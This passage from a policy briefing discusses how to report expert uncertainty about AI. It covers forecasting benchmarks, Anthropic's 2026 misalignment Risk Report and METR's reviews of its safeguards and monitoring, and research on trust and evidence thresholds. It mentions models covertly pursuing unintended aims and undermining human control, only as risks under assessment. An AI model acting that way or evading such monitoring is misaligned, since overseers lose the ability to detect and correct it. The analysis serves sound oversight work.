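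ForecastBench's comparison of AI systems with superforecasters has several weaknesses. AI systems now answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport or finance, where quick access to data helps. ForecastBench also tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. If systems that are slightly too weak had a combined 5% chance of at least one passing in each round, and the rounds were independent, the chance of at least one pass in a year of 26 rounds would be 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%.

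The complaint is fair, though somewhat overstated. The blog did mention that people debate the significance of the milestone, and 2028 was the correct median. But "bullish" suggests that superforecasters were impressed by AI, when many of them were criticising the test. Good Judgment also has an interest in the matter, because it sells superforecasters' predictions, and its own wording is questionable. It describes superforecasters as "almost 50% more accurate" than the best AI on one type of question. Their score of 0.40 was only 32% lower than the AI's 0.59 (lower is better), although the AI's score was 48% higher than theirs.

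### Agreement on a verdict but not on the reasons

Experts can also seem to agree more than they do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic divided its argument into numbered claims about what its models could do covertly, how likely various kinds of misalignment were, and whether its safeguards would prevent harm.

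METR's staff reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

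If a survey's only question were whether the risk is low, Anthropic and METR would give the same answer for different reasons. The difference becomes important with the next model. The risk may stay low as models improve if it is low because training and safeguards work, but each improvement is a reason for less reassurance if models have simply not been capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic lists possible sudden changes in capability among the limitations of its assessment.

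The terms of the review matter as well. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but they say that it made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. An expert who had read only that version might reasonably have been more reassured.

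In November METR reviewed another part of the same report, this time with extensive access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. A policymaker who heard only that the risk was low would miss that warning. When experts agree with a conclusion, a report should therefore include their main reason and what would change their minds.

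### Effects on trust

Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that people will stop trusting them. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. The 5,780 participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Verbal statements, such as that the true figure could be higher or lower, reduced it more.

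Reporting that experts disagree may do more damage than reporting a range. In a 2020 review of experiments on scientific uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reporting error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, while reporting that scientists disagreed often had negative effects. This may be because readers see a range as the result of careful measurement, but take disagreement as a sign that someone is incompetent or biased. If so, explaining the cause of a disagreement, as in the fourth numeracy briefing, should help, though these experiments did not test that.

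People can also trust a message more without being more persuaded by it. In 2022 John Kerr and colleagues gave people in Britain either a persuasive message or a balanced one about COVID-19 vaccines or nuclear power. Participants found the balanced messages at least as trustworthy, and those who began neutral or sceptical trusted them more. But the persuasive message about nuclear power produced more support for nuclear power than the balanced one did. A government that wants to persuade its readers therefore has a reason to leave out the other side, even if they would trust a balanced account more.

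All these experiments involved members of the public, and none was about AI capabilities. Ministers and their advisers may react differently, since they regularly deal with conflicting advice and can ask questions. Still, the results suggest that fear of losing trust is a weak reason to leave out a numerical range.

### How much evidence should come before policy

Expert disagreement gives governments an easy reason to postpone a decision. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective measures, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. The UN panel uses the same phrase but stresses the danger of waiting, because evidence may arrive too late to use.

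People who want more evidence before policymakers act can point out that experts have often been wrong about AI, in both directions. A rule written for one year's models may not suit the next year's. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Hasty action can also be disruptive. Tucker and colleagues cite an export-control order in June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide. The US government reversed the order after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues object that officials imposed and withdrew it at their own discretion, without a process set out in law.

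Those who favour acting sooner, including Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in 2025, argue that demanding proof favours the companies because they control much of the evidence. The United Nations panel similarly notes that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. On this view, a shortage of public evidence shows little about how safe the systems are, and governments that wait for companies to supply it may wait a long time.

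Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Companies also rarely make standardised claims that outsiders could check, so Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" their safety. These gaps undermine a company's assurance that its model is safe, but they also make it hard to write a precise legal limit on risk.

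Companies have sometimes taken precautions without proof of danger. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in Transformer that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger safeguards against biological and other weapons. The companies could neither show that the models were dangerous nor rule it out. The laboratory trial with novices later found no clear benefit from such models, but it was too small to rule one out. Its results also came months after the companies had to decide.

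Experts agree more on rules that produce evidence, such as requiring developers to report serious incidents and giving independent researchers legal protection when they test models. Casper and colleagues favour such rules, as do Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who argued for evidence-based AI policy in *Science* in 2025. These rules have costs, but they are useful whether the optimists or the pessimists are right.

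Morgan's method of working through each expert's view separately can help identify other measures of this kind. Suppose a measure would prevent a harm that would cost 100 units, and that optimists put the chance of that harm at 1% and pessimists at 20%. The measure is worth 1 unit to the optimists and 20 to the pessimists. If it costs half a unit, both groups should support it, and the minister does not need to decide who is right. If it costs 5 units, the groups will disagree about whether it is worthwhile. A minister who saw only the average probability of 10.5% would think the measure was good value, and would not learn that the optimists think it costs five times what it is worth.
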